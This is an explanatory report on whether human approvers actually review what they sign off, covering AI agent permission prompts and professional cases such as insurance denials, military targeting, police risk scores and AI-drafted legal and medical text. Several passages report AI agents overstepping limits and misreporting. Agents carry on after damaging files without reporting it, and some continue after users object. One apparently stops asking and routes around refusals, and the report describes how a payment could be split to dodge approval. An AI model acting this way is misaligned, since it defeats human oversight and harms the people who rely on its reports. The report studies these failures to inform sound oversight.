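Participants in this study almost always examined the agent's action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. Anthropic's testers behaved very differently. An order is easy to understand, costs money and comes up once in a task, much like a plan in Claude Code. The experiments did not vary these features one at a time, so they don't show which matters most. Together, though, they are evidence that people read at least some of what they approve. People seem to examine a few requests that they understand and care about, and to approve a long series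 of technical ones without looking.

### What reports of damage add

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of programming agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a weakness that would let this happen. Problems with user review were one of the causes in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of those 80, a prompt appeared but did not show what the command would do to the user's files.

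Careful reading would have helped little in either group. The 80 users had no prompt to read, and the prompts shown to the other 31 left out what they needed to know. A request to run an installation script, for example, names the script but not the changes it will make. These are failures of claims 1 and 2, and a company that told its staff to pay more attention would be addressing the wrong problem. Zhong and colleagues also attributed more of the reports to other causes, with the AI model contributing to 168 and the software around it to 218.

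Where the outcome was known, the damage could not be fully reversed in 40% of cases and took considerable effort to repair in another 29%. In 68% of the reports that described how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so an approver could not count on it to report the problem.

Of the affected users whose awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately. But people can report only what they have noticed, so damage that nobody discovered is mostly missing from the collection. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a given kind of agent failure rated it as more noticeable than did people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Such failures may be more obvious than people expect, or some of those who believed they had never experienced one may have missed it.

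A broader collection, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), lists undetected failure as a problem in 152 of 695 cases. In 38 of the 152, the agent carried a mistaken picture of the situation into later steps. An approver who sees only the latest step may find nothing wrong with it. For example, if the agent enters the wrong account number in a supplier's record on Tuesday, Thursday's payment will still match the record.

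Even a user who notices the problem and objects may not be able to stop it. In 25 of the 42 failed interventions involving the less autonomous agents in the same collection, the agent continued or went further after the user pushed back. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task. The developer could not tell whether it had found a legitimate alternative or a way around the refusals. Agents are often meant to look for another route when one is blocked, and a prompt that offers only "allow" and "refuse" lets the user reject a step but not the goal behind it. A manager who refuses a payment of 48,000 euros, for example, needs to know that the agent will not instead make two payments of 24,000 euros, each too small to require approval.

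## Professional sign-off in insurance, policing, medicine, courts and war

People in the studies of AI agents were mostly approving steps in their own work. In some professions, the law or an employer requires a doctor, police officer or lawyer to sign a decision before it affects someone else. Computers now recommend or draft many of these decisions. The evidence on how signers behave comes from company records, testimony, court decisions and a simulation with planted errors.

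### Search warrants without AI

Professionals also approve quickly where AI plays no part. US police usually need a warrant to search a home, and a judge must decide whether their application shows probable cause. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined how Utah judges reviewed such applications. The study covered more than 33,000 applications over three years, according to UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026).

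The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one application in ten within 60 seconds. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that judges approved about 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. Judges evidently turn some applications down and later accept most of those after revision, so the final approval rate understates how often they refuse.

A careful judge could still approve nearly everything, since experienced officers know the legal standard and may not submit weak requests. The review times are harder to explain this way. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so 60 seconds is enough for less than a page. After allowing for length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges probably did not read many of the approved applications carefully or in full. The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article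 contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods.

The Utah figures give a baseline for sign-off on a machine's recommendations. If judges approve 98% of ordinary police requests, typically in three minutes, an equally high approval rate for an AI system's output does not by itself show that AI has made people careless.

### Insurance denials signed in batches

Many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews. A program called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checked each test or treatment against a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for it. Claims that did not match went to the company's doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

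According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

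Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records in this process, which is stronger evidence than the speed. A doctor who spent ten minutes on a claim would still have had nothing on which to base a medical judgement. Of the six claims implied by a sign-off, claim 2 failed because the doctors' screens did not show what they were deciding, and claim 3, that the signer understood it, could hardly be true.

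Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle" requiring many more doctors. On this view, his team made the medical judgement when it wrote the list. That can be reasonable for a test that is never useful for a given condition. But then the denial letter should name the list as the reason, whereas Cigna's letters carried a doctor's signature.

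Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one such letter after a $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna had denied the claim, calling the test medically unnecessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's decision shows that an individual review can also go wrong.

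Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so most mistaken denials would never have come back to the doctor who signed them. The company sent the doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. It also had a financial reason to keep the system. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

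Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they denied nobody care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, in Becker's Payer Issues, covers the company's later and stronger rebuttal, which also answered a California lawsuit.

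Patients filed that lawsuit as a class action in July 2023 (Associated Press, 2023). They allege that Cigna broke a California requirement to examine claims individually. According to Akin Gump's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions* (2023), they cite the 1.2-second average as evidence. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who was truly rubber-stamping the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law.

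The PXDX case shows that a company can meet a requirement for a doctor's signature, at least on paper, while giving the doctor nothing to review. It is not evidence of how doctors respond to current AI models, because PXDX was a simple matching program that Cigna had adopted more than a decade before the report.

### Military targets approved in seconds

In accounts from 2023 and 2024, Israeli intelligence officers described similarly short reviews of people whom a computer system had marked as possible targets in Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), the officers said that the system, called Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that its list of potential targets reached as many as 37,000 people. They said the military knew Lavender was only 90% accurate at identifying militants, but that they still spent only seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person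 was a man.

The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes another officer, who told +972, the magazine that broke the story, that they "would invest 20 seconds for each target" and served only as a "rubber stamp". An earlier source had told Middle East Eye that it was "not feasible at all" for a person to review every AI-generated target.

If 90% accuracy means that one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who were not militants. If the officers' account is right, they checked only that each target was a man, which would remove any women among those 3,700 but none of the men.

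The Israeli military rejects this description. In a reply quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it says that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack. According to The Washington Times (2024), the military also denies using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives and says that analysts must examine each target independently. In its own description of the process, the military says that identifying a target is only one step, and that a commander makes the final decision after considering legal, operational and humanitarian factors.

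Both accounts could be partly true. Twenty seconds may have been one officer's contribution to a longer process with further checks. But an order to examine targets independently does not show that analysts under pressure followed it. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts, and none of the officers gave their names. The reporters in the Cigna case had internal spreadsheets with counts for each doctor, while the evidence here is officers' testimony against the military's description of its own rules.

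*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that if the reviews were this brief, the likely causes were fatigue, pressure to produce many targets, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking it oneself. Fatigue and pressure would lead to hurried approvals even if a person had drawn up the list.

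### A risk score that Spanish police rarely change

In Spain, police officers use a program called VioGén to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence is in danger of further abuse. The officer asks the woman questions and enters her answers, and the program adds them up using fixed weights. The result helps determine her protection, which can range from an occasional discreet check to regular patrols and a place in a shelter.

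Officers keep VioGén's risk score 95% of the time, according to the most quoted figure about the system. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces that figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave roughly the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a republished New York Times investigation. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from the 95% figure that the algorithm in effect decides how much protection a woman gets.

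That conclusion goes further than the figure allows. Unlike Cigna's doctors, the officer has questioned the person and knows the case. An officer who believes that a woman is in danger may also answer a doubtful question in a way that raises her score, and then has no need to change the result. AlgorithmWatch and Eticas Foundation both describe a power to increase the score. If officers cannot lower it, those who think a score is too high cannot record their disagreement, and the 95% overstates how often officers agree with the score.

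Among women with a negligible-risk VioGén score, about 8% later reported further harm, as did 14% of those with a low-risk score. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review examined 98 of these killings, and in 55 of them the score had been negligible or low.

A low score is not necessarily a mistake, because it means that harm is less likely, not impossible. About 85% of the women with active cases in November 2024 had low scores, but women with low scores accounted for only 56% of the reviewed killings. Women with higher scores were therefore about four times as likely to be among the victims, if the two groups are comparable. The score did contain useful information, so officers had some reason to rely on it. To find out whether they relied on it too much, researchers would need to know how many of the 55 officers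 had evidence of greater danger and kept the low score anyway.

In January 2025, the Spanish government announced a new version, VioGén 2, so the 95% figure describes the old one. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the program can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, officers must enter more information, and some victims receive a personal protection plan. Officials said they had long planned the update and that the software had helped police forces with limited resources reduce repeat attacks. The changes may make the score more accurate, but a more accurate score also gives officers less reason to question it.

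### Child-protection staff who overrode wrong scores

A computer error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see what staff do when a risk score is wrong. Hotline workers there decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a program that used public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of being removed from home scored 18 or higher, the program marked an investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

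The county later discovered that the program had miscalculated some inputs, so some workers had seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done, using 11,802 reports from before and after the program was introduced. This is again an older system, and it only gave advice.

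The workers considered more than the score on the screen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they opened an investigation in almost 60% of cases where it should have been higher, compared with about 30% where it was correct or too high. The two rates would have been the same if the workers had relied on the displayed score alone.

The investigations suggest that the workers were right. Of the families they chose to investigate in this range, social workers decided that more than half of those with an underestimated score needed services, compared with 15% of the others. When a report should have triggered a mandatory investigation, workers investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

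Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They overrode 34% of all mandatory flags and 43% of those that should not have appeared. Much of the 43% therefore reflects a general readiness to override the program, and only the difference between the two rates suggests that workers recognised wrong flags. For scores below the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

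A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the program should have calculated. It may still have been right about the child. The workers may also have been unaware of the error and acted on something alarming they heard on the phone. Either way, their decision depended on the contents of the case, so it was not a rubber stamp.

The program did influence workers. Before it began, they investigated 58% of the reports that the new rule would have required them to investigate, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They considered the score without treating it as decisive, as the county intended.

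De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The workers heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, so they could see information the faulty program had missed. They had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The program also gave only a number, and a neat summary of the reasons behind it might have discouraged them from checking the records. Because the study examined past decisions, it could not test which of these reasons mattered.

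The first reason may explain why Spanish officers seem to disagree so much less. A VioGén score comes from answers the officer has just entered, so the officer and the program have largely the same information. In Allegheny County, the call gave workers information the program did not have. The finance manager in the payment example is like the call workers if she phones the supplier, but closer to the Spanish officers if she has only the agent's summary.

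### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

In these cases a machine produced a score, a list or a match. Modern AI systems also write text, and an error can be harder to spot in a fluent letter than in a number. US doctors now receive so many patient messages that more than 100 health systems offer them AI-drafted replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The doctor sees the patient's message and a draft reply, and can send, edit or discard the draft.

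Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation published in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises the method. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors:

- a misspelled medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
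- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Five noticed the problem in the reply about the sick child.

Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so for every faulty draft, at least four doctors changed something else and left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as proof of review would have counted those doctors as careful reviewers.

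The drafts about the blood clot and the sick child were dangerous because of what they left out, which proofreading would not reveal. To notice the omissions, a doctor had to read the patient's message, form an independent opinion and then compare it with the draft. That is most of the work of writing a reply, which the draft was supposed to save.

The patients were fictional, so no one could be harmed and the doctors had no history with them. Errors were also frequent, at four in 18. Biro and colleagues suggest that seeing good drafts made the doctors less attentive. If so, doctors could miss a larger share of a more reliable system's errors, though there would be fewer to miss. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

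Doctors seem more selective in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. Discarding a draft is a refusal, so the frequent discards suggest that these doctors were not approving by habit. The edits are weaker evidence, for the reason seen in the simulation.

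They may also have discarded drafts because correcting them took too long. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI-written replies with doctors' real ones, using 146,000 conversations with 10,105 patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch. A doctor who is short of time can then either ignore the draft or send it without checking it properly.

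Human review has worked much better on notes of consultations. *For the record*, a review of research on software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what the patient said, much as Allegheny's call workers could compare the score with the call. Omissions were still hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

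### Lawyers who signed invented citations

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for everything in it, including the cases it cites. AI systems sometimes invent cases, or quotations from real ones. Checking is tedious but not difficult, since the lawyer has the whole document and can look up each citation. Unlike Cigna's doctors, the lawyer has all the information needed to refuse to sign, and a false citation or quotation is much easier to prove than a missed diagnosis.

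The researcher Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings. Its first well-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023), in which a lawyer used ChatGPT and cited invented cases. The collection contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

That total overstates the number of careless lawyers, because it includes many people who represented themselves. Among the US cases up to October 2025, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* counts 160 involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers. About 90% of the 129 firms and offices in those 114 cases were lawyers working alone or firms of up to 25 lawyers. These lawyers often have heavy caseloads and little support. They also make up a large part of the profession,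 so the 90% alone doesn't show that they check less carefully than lawyers at big firms.

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained AI-generated errors. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, some of them for human errors. The mistakes included wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that did not appear in the cases cited.

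The firm had safeguards that many organisations would consider good. It required its lawyers to complete two training modules on AI and told them in its manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". In the letter, the firm admitted that staff had not followed the AI policy and that a separate review of the citations had also missed the errors. Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them (Insurance Journal, 2026).

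In court cases, the opposing lawyers can read the same document and benefit from finding a mistake in it. Most other sign-offs lack this check, and nobody has a similar reason to examine a doctor's message to a patient or a payment to a supplier. The number of known failures in the courts may therefore reflect how easily they are discovered more than how careless lawyers are compared with other professionals.

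A second signer does not necessarily catch an error. For a Georgia decision of May 2026, Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as users of AI, and records two invented cases and two misrepresented ones. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order, and the penalties included a six-month suspension from appearing before the Supreme Court.

Sometimes the second signer has no time to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two. Claim 4, that the signer had the time and power to refuse, was at best doubtful in the local lawyer's case.

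The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models, and does not think there are that many cases. If he is right about the cause, the decline is not evidence that lawyers have started checking more carefully.

Part of the decline may also disappear as more decisions come to light. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if Charlotin counts by the date of the decision. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at only 712 at the end of December 2025, so he would have added more than 200 older cases since then. The latest quarters are likely to grow in the same way.

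### Which cases show unread approval

| Signers | Time per case | How often they agreed or missed errors | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah judges (no AI) | Median 3 minutes | Approved 98% | Some applications probably not read in full; the judiciary disputes the study |
| Cigna doctors | Average 1.2 seconds | Number of refusals unknown | Unread approval; Cigna disputes this |
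| Israeli officers | About 20 seconds, by one account | Unknown | Testimony of cursory approval; the military disputes it |
| Spanish police | Unknown | Kept about 95% of scores | High agreement only |
| Allegheny call workers | Unknown | Followed 66% of mandatory flags | Real review, better at finding scores that were too low |
| Doctors in the simulation | Unknown | Missed two thirds of errors | Poor detection; some may not have read closely |
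| Lawyers in Charlotin's collection | Unknown | No count of filings without errors | Unchecked citations in individual cases |

Only the Cigna case combines short sign-off times with evidence that the signers never had the relevant file in front of them. An invented citation proves only that the lawyer never confirmed the case existed by looking it up, and the lawyer may still have read every line of the argument. The doctors who edited a faulty draft and left the error in had evidently read at least part of the draft.

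The Spanish figure cannot show whether officers think for themselves. Spain could find out by following the approach De-Arteaga and colleagues used in Allegheny County and comparing what later happened to women whose scores officers changed with what happened to women whose scores they kept.

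## Why approvers stop reading, and whether signing makes them more careful

Judges, doctors, lawyers and programmers have all approved things they had not properly read, so individual character probably explains little of this behavior. Psychologists and engineers have studied why people do this for decades, mostly with pilots and computer users.

### The same prompt again

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further after that. This suggests that people take in less of a repeated warning, which is different from reading it and deciding to ignore it.

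Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tracked how users responded to permission warnings for three weeks outside the laboratory. By the end, users heeded the standard warnings much less. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, the decline was slower, and most users still heeded them after three weeks. At least part of the decline must therefore come from seeing the same warning repeatedly, because a new appearance should have made little difference if people had only learned that the warnings were pointless.

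Approval prompts usually have the same layout and buttons every time, so the fall in catch rates over a session in Anthropic's test is consistent with habituation. Habituation may also help explain why most of the testers missed the dangerous command even early on, since professional testers had probably clicked through many similar prompts before the study.

### Relying on a machine that is usually right

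Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, or they follow the machine's advice even when other information contradicts it. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on course while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

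The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid. They guessed, on average, that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it anyway, even though they had accurate instruments on the same screen. Telling approvers that an AI agent makes mistakes may therefore change what they believe without changing what they check.

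Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 without it. A company that looked only at this total might not notice that its people had become much worse at catching events the aid missed.

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained such errors in terms of attention. Complacency, which means checking a usually reliable machine too little, occurs mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not prevent it. Skitka's students also had to manage a joystick, and a finance manager who gets a prompt on her phone is usually busy with something else.

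### Errors that hardly ever occur

People are also worse at finding things that are rarely there. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched pictures for a target and missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Checking an invoice is a different task, but an approver who has never seen a fraudulent one may likewise stop looking too soon.

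A more reliable agent can lower the share of errors the approver catches and still result in fewer missed errors. Over 1,000 pictures, Wolfe's miss rates would mean 35 missed targets when targets were common and three when they were rare. The company is worse off only if the few remaining errors are much more expensive, as they may be when the agent handles ordinary mistakes well and a fraudster has designed the exceptions to look normal.

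### Losing the skill to judge

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Mitchell and colleagues summarise her as saying that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) cites notorious aviation cases in which pilots did not understand what the autopilot was doing or had not paid attention to it.

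The finance manager may once have matched invoices to orders herself, and known how each supplier wrote and how often it changed banks. After two years of approving an agent's matches, she remembers less of this, and a successor who never did the work never learned it. Either of them could read every word of the prompt and fail to see anything odd in it. Loss of skill makes approvers less likely to notice a problem even when habituation and complacency haven't reduced how much they read.

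Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence comes largely from other uses of AI, including an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It makes such a decline plausible for approvers but does not show how fast it happens or whether occasional practice would prevent it.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that agents could make the problem worse, though they do not claim to have observed this in a particular product. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If a tired approver accepts any fluent explanation, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it.

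### More requests than anyone can read

Even an alert and skilled approver has limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Developers there submit each change to the shared code as a proposal, which colleagues can comment on and approve. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposals between January 2024 and April 2026.

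By April 2026 the number of proposals had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many proposals to review.

| Share of proposals with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
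| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three proposals a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done as much detailed reviewing as before and handled the extra proposals by approving them without comment or leaving them to software. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so the figures don't prove that people stopped reading. But reading everything as closely as before would have taken reviewers twice as much time, and the typical proposal had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

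He and colleagues found no sign that reviewers were more careless with AI-written code than with other code. AI-written proposals received about 9% more human comments than other proposals by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This supports volume as the cause, since a general distaste for reading AI output should have produced fewer comments.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend in a different set of 54,000 to 162,000 accepted proposals per quarter. Human comments per thousand changed lines have fallen by roughly half since early 2024. Proposals with traces of AI use were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so it must come mainly from people who submit many proposals. The fall in comments is weaker evidence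 of inattention, because automated reviewers may now deal with small faults that people used to point out.

Two measures showed no sign that the thinner reviewing at He's company did damage. The share of proposals that programmers undid after accepting them fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature within two weeks.

He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and warn against reading more into it. The share of reversals shrinks as the total number of changes grows if engineers have less time to find and undo old mistakes. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. Counting reversals also misses undiscovered security holes and code that has become hard to maintain. Even with those reservations, the result challenges the view that every change needs a human reader. Either the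 automated reviews caught what people would have caught, or much of the earlier human reading prevented few mistakes that would have led to a reversal.

### When not reading is reasonable

Reading a request helps only if the request is bad and reading reveals it. Let p be the chance that the request is bad, q the chance that reading reveals the fault, L the loss if the request goes through, and c the cost of reading. Reading is then worthwhile if

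p × q × L > c

The answers can differ widely, as two requests show. The figures are invented, and the approver's time is valued at one euro a minute. The first request is to rename a file, and a mistake would take ten minutes to fix. The second is the 48,000-euro payment to a changed bank account, for which the manager can either read the screen or phone the supplier.

| Check | p | q | L | c | p × q × L |
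|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file change | 1% | 50% | €10 | €0.50 | €0.05 |
| Read the payment screen | 0.2% | 5% | €48,000 | €1 | €4.80 |
| Telephone the supplier | 0.2% | 90% | €48,000 | €15 | €86.40 |

Reading the file change costs ten times what it saves, so a programmer who approves hundreds of such prompts unread is behaving sensibly, though it would be better to stop showing them. Reading the payment screen is barely worth the minute it takes, because a fraudulent account number looks like any other. The telephone call costs 15 times as much but is clearly the better choice, and would be worthwhile even if only one in 2,880 changed accounts were fraudulent.

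When a prompt does not show what a command will do, q is close to zero, so even careful reading is not worth the effort. Approvers who have learned this from experience are right not to read those prompts, but they may also stop reading prompts that do contain the necessary information.

Some software companies have taken this argument as far as banning human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from making programming faster and people who want humans to stay accountable at every step. StrongDM, a company in the first group, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". In terms of the formula, the company is betting that automated tests can make p so small, or catch so much of what remains, that human reading is never worthwhile.

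The bet requires knowing p, and approvers rarely do. Suppose the manager wants to be 95% sure that fewer than one changed account in 2,880 is fraudulent before she stops telephoning. She would need to see about 8,600 payments to changed accounts without a fraud, and be certain that none had gone unnoticed. A few hundred uneventful approvals feel like proof of safety, but they are far too few.

The value of p also changes when someone is trying to deceive the approver. If fraudsters learn that a company does not check payments below 10,000 euros, they will ask for 9,900. A policy of not reading can therefore raise the low error rate that justified it. Each careful check also helps the company estimate how many bad requests it is receiving, a benefit the formula leaves out.

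The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. The manager spends the 15 minutes, but the company would lose the 48,000 euros. If an undetected fraud would cost her personally the equivalent of 500 euros in embarrassment and lost bonus, the call is worth 90 cents to her, and she has no selfish reason to make it. Cigna's doctors had even less reason to open a file, because the patient bore the loss from a wrong denial.

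Rational calculation is only part of the explanation. Skitka's students believed their aid often failed and could have checked it at a glance, yet they followed it even when the evidence contradicted it.

### Making approvers answer for their decisions

If approvers neglect losses that fall on others, holding them accountable for the outcome should make them more careful. The experiments offer some support for this, but less than one might expect.

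Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effect of accountability in 2000 with a flight task much like the one above. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation bias errors. A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students pick out enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the better one, but only when they were not held accountable. This is weak evidence, because each group had only about 13 people, assuming the groups were equal in size.

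Professionals responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated airliners fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, whether or not they had been made accountable. But the feeling may not have caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

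One possible reason for the difference is that students in an experiment normally answer to nobody, so accountability is new to them. Airline pilots already have their licence and several hundred passengers to think about, so a researcher's instruction adds little. A finance manager is more like the pilot, so reminding her that she is responsible for payments will probably have little effect. The effect might be larger at a company whose approvers have never had to justify a decision.

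What approvers are held accountable for probably matters too. The student results suggest that they should have to defend the accuracy of their decisions. An approver who expects questions only about delays has an incentive to approve faster.

### Whether a signature brings care

Many organisations hope that signing will create this sense of responsibility by itself. Examples from professional work are discouraging, since foreclosure staff signed sworn statements, Cigna's doctors signed denials and lawyers signed briefs that cited invented court cases. These examples show that signing does not guarantee care, but they cannot show how much less careful the same people would have been if they hadn't had to sign.

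For several years, experiments seemed to show that people cheat less if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. The supposed reason was that signing first made them think about honesty before they answered. In the first of three studies in a 2012 paper, 101 people reported how many puzzles they had solved and were paid accordingly. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% claimed too many, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. Governments in several countries redesigned forms to make use of this finding.

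Six later studies with 5,794 people found no benefit from signing first (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020, *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*). The original paper's five authors all co-wrote the new one. The last study repeated the original puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, more than 12 times as many as the original, and found that signing first had no effect on how many people cheated, how much they cheated, or what expenses they claimed.

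In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson report that the 2012 paper's insurance study, with more than 13,000 customers, contained fabricated data, and that someone had moved rows between groups in the puzzle study's spreadsheet. They conclude that two people had independently faked data for the same paper. The journal has retracted it.

Kristal and colleagues tested whether it matters where people sign, and they make no claim about whether signing is better than not signing. One of their studies bears slightly on that question. In it, 444 people rolled dice and reported the total, and higher totals earned them more lottery tickets. Some signed first, some signed last and some did not sign. All three groups exaggerated slightly, and their average totals did not differ.

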